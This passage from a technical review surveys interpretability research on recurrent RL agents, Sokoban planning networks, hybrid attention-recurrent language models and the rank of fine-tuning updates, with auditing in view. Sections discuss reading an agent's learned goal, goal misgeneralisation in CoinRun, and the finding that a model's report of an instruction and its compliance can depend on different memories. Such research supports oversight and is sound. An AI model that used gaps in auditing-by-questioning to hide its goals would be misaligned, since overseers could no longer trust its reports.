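over many steps is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. It is negative if the two runs converge and positive if they separate. If the distance shrinks by 1% per step, for example, the exponent is about −0.01, and after 1,000 steps less than 0.01% of the disturbance is left. Over 1,000 steps, trained agents had mostly negative exponents and untrained networks had positive ones. This held for GRU agents in mazes and for GRU and Mamba agents in the game Jumper.

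The hidden state returned to within about 0.00001 of where it started in the full state space, not just in a two-dimensional plot, which is evidence of a cycle. A negative exponent alone does not establish one, because runs also converge when a network settles at a fixed point. The team had discarded runs that did not settle, so the 0.00001 figure describes only those that did. In Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving opponents or prey, some disturbances led to long detours before the state approached a stable pattern again.

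### Whether resets create the loops

An agent that has settled on a route through an unchanging level gets the same observations in the same order on every attempt, so its hidden state may loop only because its inputs repeat.

The paper's own theorem shows that any network that gradually forgets its past will trace a loop when its input repeats, whatever the network computes. Suppose that each step multiplies the difference between any two hidden states by at most c, where c is less than 1. If the input repeats every T steps, one repetition multiplies the difference by at most cᵀ, so all starting states converge to the same loop. With c = 0.95 and T = 50, at most about 8% of the difference is left after one repetition and less than 0.001% after five.

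Li and colleagues reply that they did not reset the hidden state between attempts. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the repeated input could still impose the rhythm. In a second, better reply, they started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it a recorded sequence of observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps. Many starting states ended up on stable loops, but most of these loops produced the wrong actions. In the actual game, those actions would have taken the agent elsewhere and changed its observations, breaking the loop. Only a few clusters of loops produced the actions that lead to the recorded observations.

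A loop that sustains itself during play therefore needs both suitable learned weights and a repeating level. This counters the claim that the loops are trivial, but does not show they would exist without resets. The team accepts that agents in tasks without separate attempts might settle at fixed points or behave chaotically.

The check that trained networks shrink differences at each step is also weaker than it looks. In one maze agent, every eigenvalue of a linear approximation indicated decay at 50 successive states. But differences can still grow temporarily when the eigenvectors aren't orthogonal, so the paired simulations are better evidence.

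### Cycles that mirror routes

Li and colleagues also tested whether similar routes have similar cycles. They turned each route into a map that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, and represented each cycle by the average of its hidden states. In maze agents with Mamba layers, the distance between two routes correlated with the distance between their cycles at 0.95. In Jumper, the correlation was 0.85 for Mamba agents and 0.75 for GRU agents.

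They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each set of data, that vary together as closely as possible. Correlations between routes and cycles stayed above 0.7 for ten pairs. For comparison, they constructed artificial states that produced the same actions but were otherwise random. For these states, the correlations dropped sharply after three pairs.

That comparison should be stricter. The artificial states did not depend on what the agent observed, whereas similar routes lead to similar observations. An untrained recurrent network that received those observations would have been a better control, because it might reproduce some of the geometry.

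An experiment with one type of maze agent provides more direct evidence. A new agent usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when the researchers started it with a hidden state from an established cycle. It still needed only about 50 when they kept the directions most closely correlated with routes and randomised all the others. When they randomised just the route-correlated directions, the advantage disappeared. The information about the route therefore lies in a limited set of directions in the agent's activity. The team did not decompose the weights.

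The results fit the theoretical picture of many tasks in one network. Following a single route takes one loop, which can lie in a plane, but all the routes together spread over at least ten directions. The correlated directions also have an advantage over activity components because the researchers chose them by their relation to behaviour, not by variance. But the method needs a description of behaviour in advance. The maps used here record only where an agent went, so the method would find directions related to routes and could miss directions related to why the agent took them.

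### Plans in Sokoban agents

On a familiar level, an agent can repeat what worked before, but a new puzzle requires planning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies examine agents with a design called DRC. These agents learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what each move does.

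The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board. The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activity as input. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and did so far better than probes given only a picture of the board. Adding the activity of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores its plan square by square.

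To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' directions to the activity at a few squares. Adding them in the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, even though every step lowers its reward. The plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and the team concluded that the agent paces to gain time for computation. Someone who saw only the extra steps might mistake the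 pacing for a fault or a strange preference.

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels without using probes and found that many simply represent future movement in one direction. If the "push right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. They classed 59 channels as path channels. Erasing what these had stored from one step to the next reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

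The kernels show how the network builds a plan. Some start short path segments at boxes and targets. Others copy activity from one square to the next, so segments grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it. If two paths for a box compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the team removed the weights between the two competing channels in an example level, both paths stayed active.

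This resembles the winner-take-all competition between tasks in the theory of Marschall and colleagues, but it comes from direct inhibition rather than from a gain shared by all units. It is also more selective, because separate long-term channels can store a later push through the same square without entering the competition.

A test on a larger board supported this account. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and the researchers predicted that stronger copying kernels would stabilise longer paths. When they multiplied these kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. A probe chose the moves because the original output layer accepts only one board size. The researchers also found the same kinds of kernels in four other trained networks.

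### Whether a few global modes would have found the plans

None of the three Sokoban studies decomposed the weights into modes, but we can work out roughly what they would have found. On a 10 × 10 board, we can treat one layer as an ordinary recurrent network whose matrix has a row and a column for each channel at each square, or 3,200 of each. Some of its weights copy "push right" activity to the next square on the right. There are nine such copies in each of the ten rows of the board, all equally strong, so singular value decomposition of these weights alone gives 90 modes of equal strength. On a 40 × 40 board, the same kernel would give 1,560.

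A few global modes would therefore probably have missed the plans. The copying rule is simple, since a 3 × 3 kernel between two channels has only nine weights, but the number of modes grows with the size of the board. There would be no natural point at which to truncate them, as with the chain of units that Bordelon and colleagues describe. When singular values are equal, the decomposition also isn't unique, so a single mode could mix squares from all over the board and not match any path a person would recognise. The real kernels are less regular than this example, and several act together through gates, which would make the modes harder to interpret.

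Components of activity across the whole board would probably do little better, because boxes and walls are in different places in every level, which would spread the variance over many combinations of squares.

At a single square, by contrast, a few directions are enough. The probe for box movements uses five directions in the space of a layer's 32 channels, one for each of the four ways a box can move and one for "never". An analyst who decomposed the weights between channels separately for each neighbouring square might well find the copying rule. But the analyst would need to know that the network applies the same rule at every square. Convolutional networks do this by design, but nothing in the design of an ordinary recurrent network or a language model indicates such a repeated rule.

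### Reading a goal

The Sokoban work also comes closest to reading an agent's learned objective from its internals. During training, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the path channels partly measure how good a path is, since targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity. Longer paths do not have lower values, as they would if this measure matched the reward. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because segments grow a few squares at a time and the shorter path connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

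They call the difference between the reward and the learned measure benign, and present the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This goes further than the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, an overlapping team. That paper found no representation of the value of competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by evaluating several plans and choosing the best. The later paper supports its claim with a much more detailed mechanism, but calling the channel activity a value is still an interpretation.

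The researchers also knew the game and its rewards, so they could look for a specific difference, which they found in channels and kernels. None of these studies of recurrent agents has identified an unintended goal from an agent's modes. Hawes and Nolan connect modes to location and its correction, and Li and colleagues connect cycles to routes.

One of the Procgen games that Li and colleagues used is CoinRun. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent could learn to reach either the coin or the end of the level. Matching cycles to routes could not show which goal it had learned, because both goals produce the same route until someone moves the coin. A direct test would train recurrent agents this way, ask an analyst to predict from their modes which goal each one had learned, and then move the coin to check the predictions.

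## What modes could mean in hybrid language models

A simple recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by the same weight matrix at every step, so an analyst can decompose that matrix once and use the result for any input. The recurrent layers in many current language models instead compute a new transition matrix for every token (a word or part of a word). Hybrid models also contain attention layers, which have no fixed-size state. Some tools for finding modes still work on such models, but the classical analysis of eigenvectors and decay rates does not apply directly.

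### Two kinds of memory

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called the key, value and query. It stores every key and value in a list called the KV cache. For each new token, it compares the query with all the stored keys and returns an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches. The model can therefore look up any earlier token directly, but the cache grows with the text.

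The recurrent layers also compute keys, values and queries, but they write everything into a matrix of fixed size, the recurrent state. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares models in which each recurrent layer has 16 parallel heads, each with a state of 128 × 128 numbers. This gives 262,144 numbers per layer, which happens to equal the number of weights in the recurrent matrix of Hawes and Nolan's agent. But the numbers in the state are activity, not weights, and they change with every token.

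Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers in different ways. Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, so its 4-billion-parameter version has 24 recurrent and 8 attention layers. Falcon-H1 runs attention and a Mamba layer in parallel in each block.

### One step of Gated DeltaNet

*SPARE* (2026) writes the update for one head as

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

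o_t = S_t q_t

S is the state, o is the output, and k, v and q are the token's key, value and query. For each token, the layer also computes two numbers between 0 and 1. α_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and β_t sets how strongly it writes. *STEPQuant* (2026) explains the update in three steps. The layer shrinks the old state, uses the new key to read out what the state holds for that key, and then corrects the state by part of the difference between that readout and the new value.

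Suppose the state holds the value (1, 0) for the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2) for the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with key (1, 0), value (3, 1), α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

```
old state      after decay      new state
| 1  0 |       | 0.9  0.0 |     | 1.95  0.0 |
| 0  2 |       | 0.0  1.8 |     | 0.50  1.8 |
```

After the decay, a query of (1, 0) returns (0.9, 0). The new value differs from this by (2.1, 1), and the update adds half of that difference, (1.05, 0.5), to the first column. The same query now returns (1.95, 0.5), halfway between the decayed value and the new one. The value for the other key has only decayed, from (0, 2) to (0, 1.8).

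Each token thus adds one rank-one term to the state. A Hopfield network also stores each item as a rank-one term, but in its weights. Gated DeltaNet computes these terms from the text as it runs, and its weights stay the same.

### Why the eigenvectors keep changing

Collecting the terms that contain the old state gives

S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + β_t v_t k_tᵀ, with A_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

A_t has the same role as W in a linear recurrent network. If the key has length one, A_t multiplies the component along the key by α_t(1 − β_t) and any component perpendicular to it by α_t. In the example, the factors are 0.45 along (1, 0) and 0.9 along (0, 1).

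If the next token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the same α and β, the factors are still 0.45 and 0.9, but the strongly shrunk direction is now (0.6, 0.8). The combined transition over the two tokens has eigenvalues of about 0.62 and 0.27, which are not products of the single-step factors. Its eigenvectors are about 75 degrees apart, although they were at right angles in each single step. Three tokens in a row can produce complex eigenvalues and therefore rotation, which no single step of this kind can produce. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) describes variants whose transitions can rotate the stored content within one step, but they run at about half the speed in one configuration.

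An analyst can therefore compute eigenvectors for a particular token or passage, but not for the model alone. Repeated input is an exception. If the same tokens recur in the same order and produce the same keys and gates each time, the product of their transitions is a fixed matrix with its own eigenvectors. Ordinary text doesn't repeat in this way, but the input to Li and colleagues' Mamba agents came close because the agents played the same level again and again.

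Decay rates have the same problem, since a memory's half-life depends on the text as well as the weights. With a constant α of 0.99, a memory that no later key overwrites halves in about 69 tokens, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. But α varies by token. If it alternates between 0.99 and 0.999, the half-life is about 125 tokens, and a single token with α = 0.05 removes 95% of the state. A later token with the same key and a β of 0.9 removes 90% of that one memory and leaves the others nearly intact.

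Attention layers fit the classical analysis even less well. After 1,000 tokens, an attention head has stored 1,000 key-value pairs, and one token later it has stored 1,001. Eigenvectors require a map from a space to itself, but the map from one stored state to the next goes from a smaller space to a larger one.

Attention and recurrent layers are not interchangeable, so an analyst who studies only the recurrent ones could miss part of what a hybrid model computes. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) proved that the two differ on a task in which a model must apply a series of functions given in its prompt, each to the result of the one before. With two functions, three attention layers can do this, but one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers cannot. The proof covers only prompts of at least 2¹⁰²⁴ tokens, even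 for the smallest models, so it shows a difference in principle but predicts little about real models.

The weight matrices in hybrid models still have modes. The matrices that turn a token's activity into keys, values, queries and gates are fixed after training, and singular value decomposition works on them as on any others. Auditors have read weight changes in Qwen3.5-4B, as a later section describes. Such a mode shows how the layer writes to its memory or reads from it, but how long the memory lasts also depends on the text that follows.

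### What each memory carries

Researchers can also test what each of the two memories does without decomposing anything, by keeping one and resetting the other. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran a model on a context, saved both memories, and then had it process a question with only one of them. All the layers processed the question normally, so the test isolates what each memory carries over from the context.

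In two tasks, the model had to give an item from a small dictionary or a list. In the other two, the context contained either an instruction to answer only in a certain language or a description of a persona, such as a pirate, and the question was an ordinary one in English. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

| | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Recurrent only | Attention only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Recurrent only | Attention only |
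|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 0 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| List position | 100 | 0 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 83 |
| Language | 97 | 70 | 1 | 94 | 79 | 1 |
| Persona | 69 | 49 | 14 | 71 | 28 | 6 |

The attention cache thus carried the specific items, and the recurrent state carried most of the instruction about how to answer. Resetting one memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, which might account for some of the failures. The team therefore combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another that used a different dictionary and language. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the value from the attention cache's context in the language of the recurrent state's context. This is stronger evidence than the resets because both memories came from ordinary contexts.

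The split is less clean in larger Falcon models. In the 34-billion-parameter version, the recurrent state alone gave the right language in 41% of cases and the attention cache alone in 25%. For personas, the cache did better, with 33% against 18%. In the swap test, only about 71% of answers had both the expected value and the expected language, compared with about 95% for the largest Qwen3.5 model in the study, which has 27 billion parameters. Falcon-H1's parallel arrangement of layers may not explain this gap, because Falcon-H1 and Qwen3.5 also differ in their recurrent layers and training.

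In another test, Qwen3.5-9B had to say which language it was supposed to use. With only the attention cache, it gave the language's English name in 90% of cases but answered in the language itself in 5%. With only the recurrent state, it gave the English name in 10% of cases and answered in the language in 95%. This matters for audits that rely on questioning, because a model's report of an instruction and its compliance with it can depend on different memories.

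The recurrent state also seems to keep the gist of a list without its exact items. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state wrongly confirmed absent but related words, such as "sleep", in 87% of cases, and unrelated words in 10%. With both memories, it made neither mistake.

These experiments are easy to get wrong. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations don't use a restored recurrent state when the question is entered as a block of several tokens. The program gives no error, and the result looks like proof that the state holds no information. The team therefore checked that restoring the state changed each model's output.

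### Recurrent layers that build the query

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) showed that recurrent layers play a part in looking up facts. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and a question about one of them. The researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B short after different layers. It retrieved answers no better than chance until the layers they kept included a particular attention layer, which they call the reader.

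They then switched off the recurrent layers in blocks of three, leaving everything else in place. Without the first block, accuracy fell to 1%. Replacing this block with a linear map applied to each token separately restored accuracy to 100%, so for this task the block only has to preserve which token is which. Removing the block just before the reader cut the share of the reader's attention that went to the correct entry from 83% to 6%, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for the loss.

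A removal test would therefore suggest that this second block is unnecessary. But when the researchers copied its output at the last token from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying any other block's output had no effect. The second block mainly determines the reader's query and hardly affects the stored keys. Copying only its recurrent state, just before the last token, also redirected 99% of answers.

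This fits the results of Afendulev and colleagues. They reset the recurrent state before the question, so the recurrent layers could still build a query from the question, and the attention cache could supply the answer.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis in six Qwen3.5 models. The last model in the table activates only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The third column gives accuracy after removing all the listed blocks. The fourth gives the share of answers that changed to the other prompt's target when the researchers copied all those blocks' outputs at the same time.

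| Model | Blocks that set the query | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

Blocks are much coarser than modes, but this is one of the few cases where researchers followed a single operation through models of increasing size. In the two largest models, no single block could redirect the answer. The 27B model also kept perfect accuracy without any of its five blocks, although copying them redirected nearly every answer. Truncation tests also work by removal, so they could miss a mechanism like this too. In the two Qwen models that the team checked, the three-layer blocks could not be reduced to one layer, since copying a single layer changed no answers.

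The operation transfers between different designs. The researchers removed the corresponding blocks from Granite 4.0, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, and inserted a block from Qwen3.5, connected by fitted linear maps. Accuracy rose from 1% without any block to 92% in the smaller pair of models, and from 0% to 94% in the larger pair. In the reverse direction, the larger pair reached only 46%, compared with 35% without any block. But the successful transfers suggest that two models can share a function even though their recurrent updates, and hence their transition matrices, have different forms.

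### How much the recurrent memory contributes

In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured both memories, attention and the recurrent state, on longer and more realistic tasks, including questions about documents averaging 84,000 tokens. To test each one alone, they either blocked attention to the context or reset the recurrent state between the context and the question. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both memories, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with recurrence alone.

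Attention alone preserved 63% of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the context, and 46% when it did not. The recurrent state therefore matters more when the model has to infer an answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised overall accuracy to 34.6% and attention-only accuracy to 25.0%, but recurrent-only accuracy stayed at about 5%. In a text-based adventure game, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 27% to 78.5%. Attention-only success rose from 6% to 52%, but recurrent-only success rose only from 2.5% to 4%. An analyst who examined only the recurrent state would have missed most of this improvement.

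The imbalance comes partly from training. Lee and colleagues added a second training objective in which the model had to answer without attention to the context. Recurrent-only accuracy rose to 22.8%, attention-only accuracy was 23.7%, and overall accuracy reached 38.5%. The fixed-size state can therefore hold much more of the relevant content than the original model stored in it. Recurrent-only retrieval probably failed in the experiments of Afendulev and colleagues at least partly because of how those models learned to divide the work, and not only because the state is limited.

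### The rank of the recurrent state

In linear attention, the state is a matrix, so singular value decomposition gives it modes. These modes describe the memory at one moment in one text, whereas the modes of a weight matrix describe the trained network. Each token adds one rank-one term to the state, so after t tokens the state has rank at most t, as Nazari and Rusch (2026) point out in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*.

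Stable rank measures how evenly the state uses its directions. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. The new state in the two-key example has a stable rank of about 1.6 out of a possible 2. Trained states use their directions far less evenly. In a head of a 370-million-parameter model, Nazari and Rusch found a long tail of weak singular values, which agrees with earlier reports of low-rank states.

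The model can still depend on weak modes of the state, even though they may be hard to read. The output is S times the query, so when a query points along a weak mode, the output comes from that mode alone. Noise along a strong mode can then overwhelm this signal. Nazari and Rusch proved that the worst-case amplification of relative error is at least √(d/r) for a state with d dimensions, full rank and stable rank r. This bound is 4 when d = 128 and r = 8.

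Removing parts of the memory is a better test. Nazari and Rusch could often delete about half of the key and query channels, and so half of the state, with only a modest loss in language modelling. They tested recurrent models with up to 7 billion parameters and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. But they removed individual channels instead of truncating singular modes, and keeping 64 of 128 channels still leaves many more than a few. Qwen3.5-9B could still retrieve items from long texts, possibly because its attention layers store them separately.

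*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that heads fall into two groups, those whose effective rank stays close to zero and those whose effective rank grows quickly to an upper limit. (Stable rank is never below 1 for a nonzero matrix, so these values must be on a different scale.) Each head stayed in its group across very different inputs, which suggests that training fixes a head's type even though the text determines the contents of its state. The low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning, while many of the high-rank heads were redundant. This is encouraging for few-mode accounts, because the heads that matter most for reasoning may also be the simplest to describe. Further work is needed to find out whether their few directions mean the same thing in different texts.

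### Very large activations

An analyst could also apply principal component analysis to the activity that passes between layers. A few entries in this activity are several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. Su, Sun and colleagues found these massive activations in 12 public hybrid checkpoints with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). They occur mainly at tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of content, usually the first token of the text, and peak just before each attention layer.

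Su and colleagues did not compute principal components, but a rough calculation shows that massive activations could easily dominate the leading ones. Suppose the activity has 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, except that one of them jumps to 1,000 on the first token of every 1,000-token text. If an analyst pools all the tokens, that coordinate alone accounts for about 20% of the variance. If it jumps to 3,000 instead, its share is about 69%.

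Whether they do depends on what the analyst records. Dropping the first token, or comparing only the last tokens of different prompts, would remove most of the effect. The choice of layer matters too. In 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrids with one attention layer in every 12, activity between two peaks averaged 18% of the smaller peak. With one attention layer in every three, it averaged 78%, so almost any layer would show the effect.

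A component of this kind would reveal little about the text, because a model processes tokens in order and its activity at the first token cannot depend on anything that comes later. The model does rely on that activity, however. Su and colleagues took six Gated DeltaNet hybrids with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and set the four largest entries of the first token to zero before each attention layer. Mean accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. In two of these models, they also deleted four random entries, which made hardly any difference. Unlike the sixth activity component in Hawes and Nolan's agent, massive activations have high variance as well as a large effect, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from them about the model's goal in a particular text.

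### Looped transformers

Dynamical modes are well defined again in looped transformers, which pass their activity through the same block of layers many times before producing an output. For a fixed text x, the loop has the form

z_{r+1} = F(z_r; x)

where z_r contains the activity for all tokens after r passes. The map F stays the same from one pass to the next, so it can have fixed points, and each fixed point has a Jacobian matrix with eigenvectors and eigenvalues. These eigenvalues describe how the computation settles on one text. They do not describe how memory fades from token to token.

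Many of these models do settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that each layer in the looped block often reaches its own fixed point, so the activity repeats the same cycle on every pass. *Solve the Loop* (2026) shows that the distance to the fixed point shrinks geometrically with each pass, under an assumption like the one in Li and colleagues' theorem about repeated inputs.

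In the looped model Huginn, tokens in the same text converge after different numbers of passes. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged once its activity changes by less than 2% per pass. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and the number of passes it needed was 0.14. An analyst who stopped the loop early would therefore linearise some tokens near their fixed points and others far from them.

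*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains why a useful loop needs to receive the text on every pass. If the loop receives the text only at the start, a fixed point whose eigenvalues are all below 1 in magnitude attracts every nearby state, which erases the differences between texts. Supplying the text on every pass makes the fixed point and its eigenvectors change with the text.

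Complex or negative eigenvalues can make the activity oscillate as it settles. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows this in a toy loop with eight units, where successive updates rotated as they shrank. A standard bound guaranteed convergence only for weights scaled by less than 0.117, but the loop still settled at 0.25 and began to wander at 0.30. Such bounds can therefore be much too strict.

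*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that damping can remove such oscillations without moving the fixed points. For example, if each pass averages the old state with the new one, an eigenvalue of −1.2 becomes (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1, so an unstable oscillation turns into rapid convergence. Two loops can thus have very different eigenvalues and still reach the same answer.

Once a loop has settled, further passes add no information. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that the Jacobian then stays constant, so it cannot show which steps led to the answer. Explaining those steps requires studying the earlier passes, where the Jacobian is still changing.

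The number of modes is another obstacle. For a text of 100 tokens and a width of 1,000, the state has 100,000 numbers and the Jacobian has as many eigenvalues. A few-mode account would hold only if a small number of these modes controlled the answer and their eigenvectors had the same role in many texts.

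## How concentrated weight changes are in large language models

An analyst who has copies of a hybrid model from before and after a round of training can decompose the weight change ΔW in any type of layer. In small networks trained on one task, a few modes of ΔW reproduced most of what training had added. For large language models, some researchers describe ΔW as low-rank, while others find that it uses nearly every available direction.

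Most studies concern fine-tuning, the further training of a model that can already predict text. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, and developers call it instruction tuning when the examples pair requests with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. These methods change the weights differently, but much of the disagreement between studies comes from different uses of the word "rank".

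### Five measures of rank

Strictly speaking, the rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. In practice hardly any singular value of ΔW is exactly zero, so the strict rank is nearly always the maximum, which is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Researchers therefore use softer measures. Most of these depend on how the energy of the matrix, the sum of its squared singular values, spreads over its directions. The share of direction i is

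p_i = s_i² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Suppose a matrix has ten singular values, one equal to 6 and nine equal to 2. Its energy, the sum of their squares, is 36 + 9 × 4 = 72. The stable rank, which Nazari and Rusch used to describe the recurrent state, is the energy divided by the largest squared singular value, or 72/36 = 2. The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy, here 64.8. The strongest direction holds 36 and each of the others holds 4, so the 90% energy rank is 9.

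| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | singular values of at least 1% of the largest | 10 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i log q_i), where q_i = s_i / Σ s | 9.1 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions holding 90% of the energy | 9 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p_i² | 3.6 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 2 |

The participation ratio is the same quantity as the effective number of components that Clark and colleagues reported for the fruit fly's wiring.

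Three of these measures are closely related. The formula

R_α = (p₁^α + p₂^α + …)^(1/(1−α))

counts the nonzero directions when α is 0, gives the participation ratio when α is 2, and approaches the stable rank as α grows without limit. The threshold count is the first of these with the tiniest singular values left out. A larger α gives the strongest directions more influence, so a matrix with a few strong directions and many weak ones gets a high rank at one end of the family and a low rank at the other. One researcher could call the example full-rank and another could call it roughly rank two, and both would have calculated correctly.

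### Comparing an update with noise

These numbers mean little without a comparison, because even a matrix of independent random numbers has some directions that are stronger than others. If the matrix is square with n rows and its entries have variance 1, its energy is about n² and its largest singular value is about 2√n, so its stable rank is about n²/(4n) = n/4, a quarter of the maximum. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight change with a stable rank of 250 would therefore look just like noise by this measure.

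Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared all five measures with their values for noise. He trained every attention and feedforward weight of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 10,000 instruction examples. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives each measure as a share of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices.

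| Measure | Instruction tuning | Noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

The update had almost the same threshold count as noise, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower. Its strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. A single outlier in each matrix does not explain the gap in stable rank, because without the strongest direction the stable rank was still only 12.6% of the maximum, compared with 44.0% for noise.

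The update therefore has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail holds most of the energy. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary 1% cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 10% lowers the count to 79% for the update but only to 96% for noise.

The gap between the update's stable rank and that of noise varies by type of matrix, which the averages don't show. In the matrices that compute queries, which have 896 rows and columns, the update's stable rank was about 29, compared with 226 for noise. In the smaller matrices that compute values, it was about 32, compared with 68 for noise.

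The shapes of the matrices allow a rough estimate of how many directions hold 90% of the energy. Each of the model's 24 layers has five matrices with a maximum rank of 896 and two with a maximum rank of 128. The maximum for all 168 matrices is therefore

24 × (5 × 896 + 2 × 128) = 113,664

Taking 54.1% of this gives about 61,500 directions, against about 81,400 for noise. The estimate assumes that every type of matrix has the average share. With the overall average unchanged, the total would be about 70,000 if the share in the small matrices were 30%, and about 48,000 if it were 90%. The estimate also counts the directions needed to capture 90% of the energy in each matrix separately. Pooling the energy of all the matrices would require fewer directions if some matrices had changed much more than others, but still tens of thousands unless the change was very uneven.

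That is far too many directions for a person to read, but the count is based on energy, so some of them may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

Altaf also measured 13 pairs of public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was always between 91% and 99% of the maximum, so the rank is extensive by this measure. Stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise, with no clear trend with model size. The developers trained these models in different ways, so the pairs cannot isolate the effect of size. Like the other language models in this section, these models are all transformers without recurrent layers, so the results apply to hybrids only by analogy.

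### What the shape of a spectrum cannot reveal

A concentrated update would be useful to auditors if it indicated a particular kind of training. To test whether it does, Altaf fine-tuned the same model on other data, using the same number of tokens and the same settings. One run used Wikipedia articles, another used Python code, and a third used the Wikipedia articles with the words in each article scrambled.

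The stable rank of the weight update was 9.7% of the maximum for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code. Training on code for 2.7 times as many steps raised the code figure to 11.4%, a bigger change than switching between the three kinds of data. Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%, although a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies. Altaf tested whether that update simply pushes the model towards common words, but the updates for instructions and code did this too, so the greater concentration is still unexplained.

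He then trained the instruction-tuned model on 10,000 pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. In a control run, he swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs, so there was no overall preference to learn. On unseen pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance. The weight updates from the two runs had almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%, and the same overall size.

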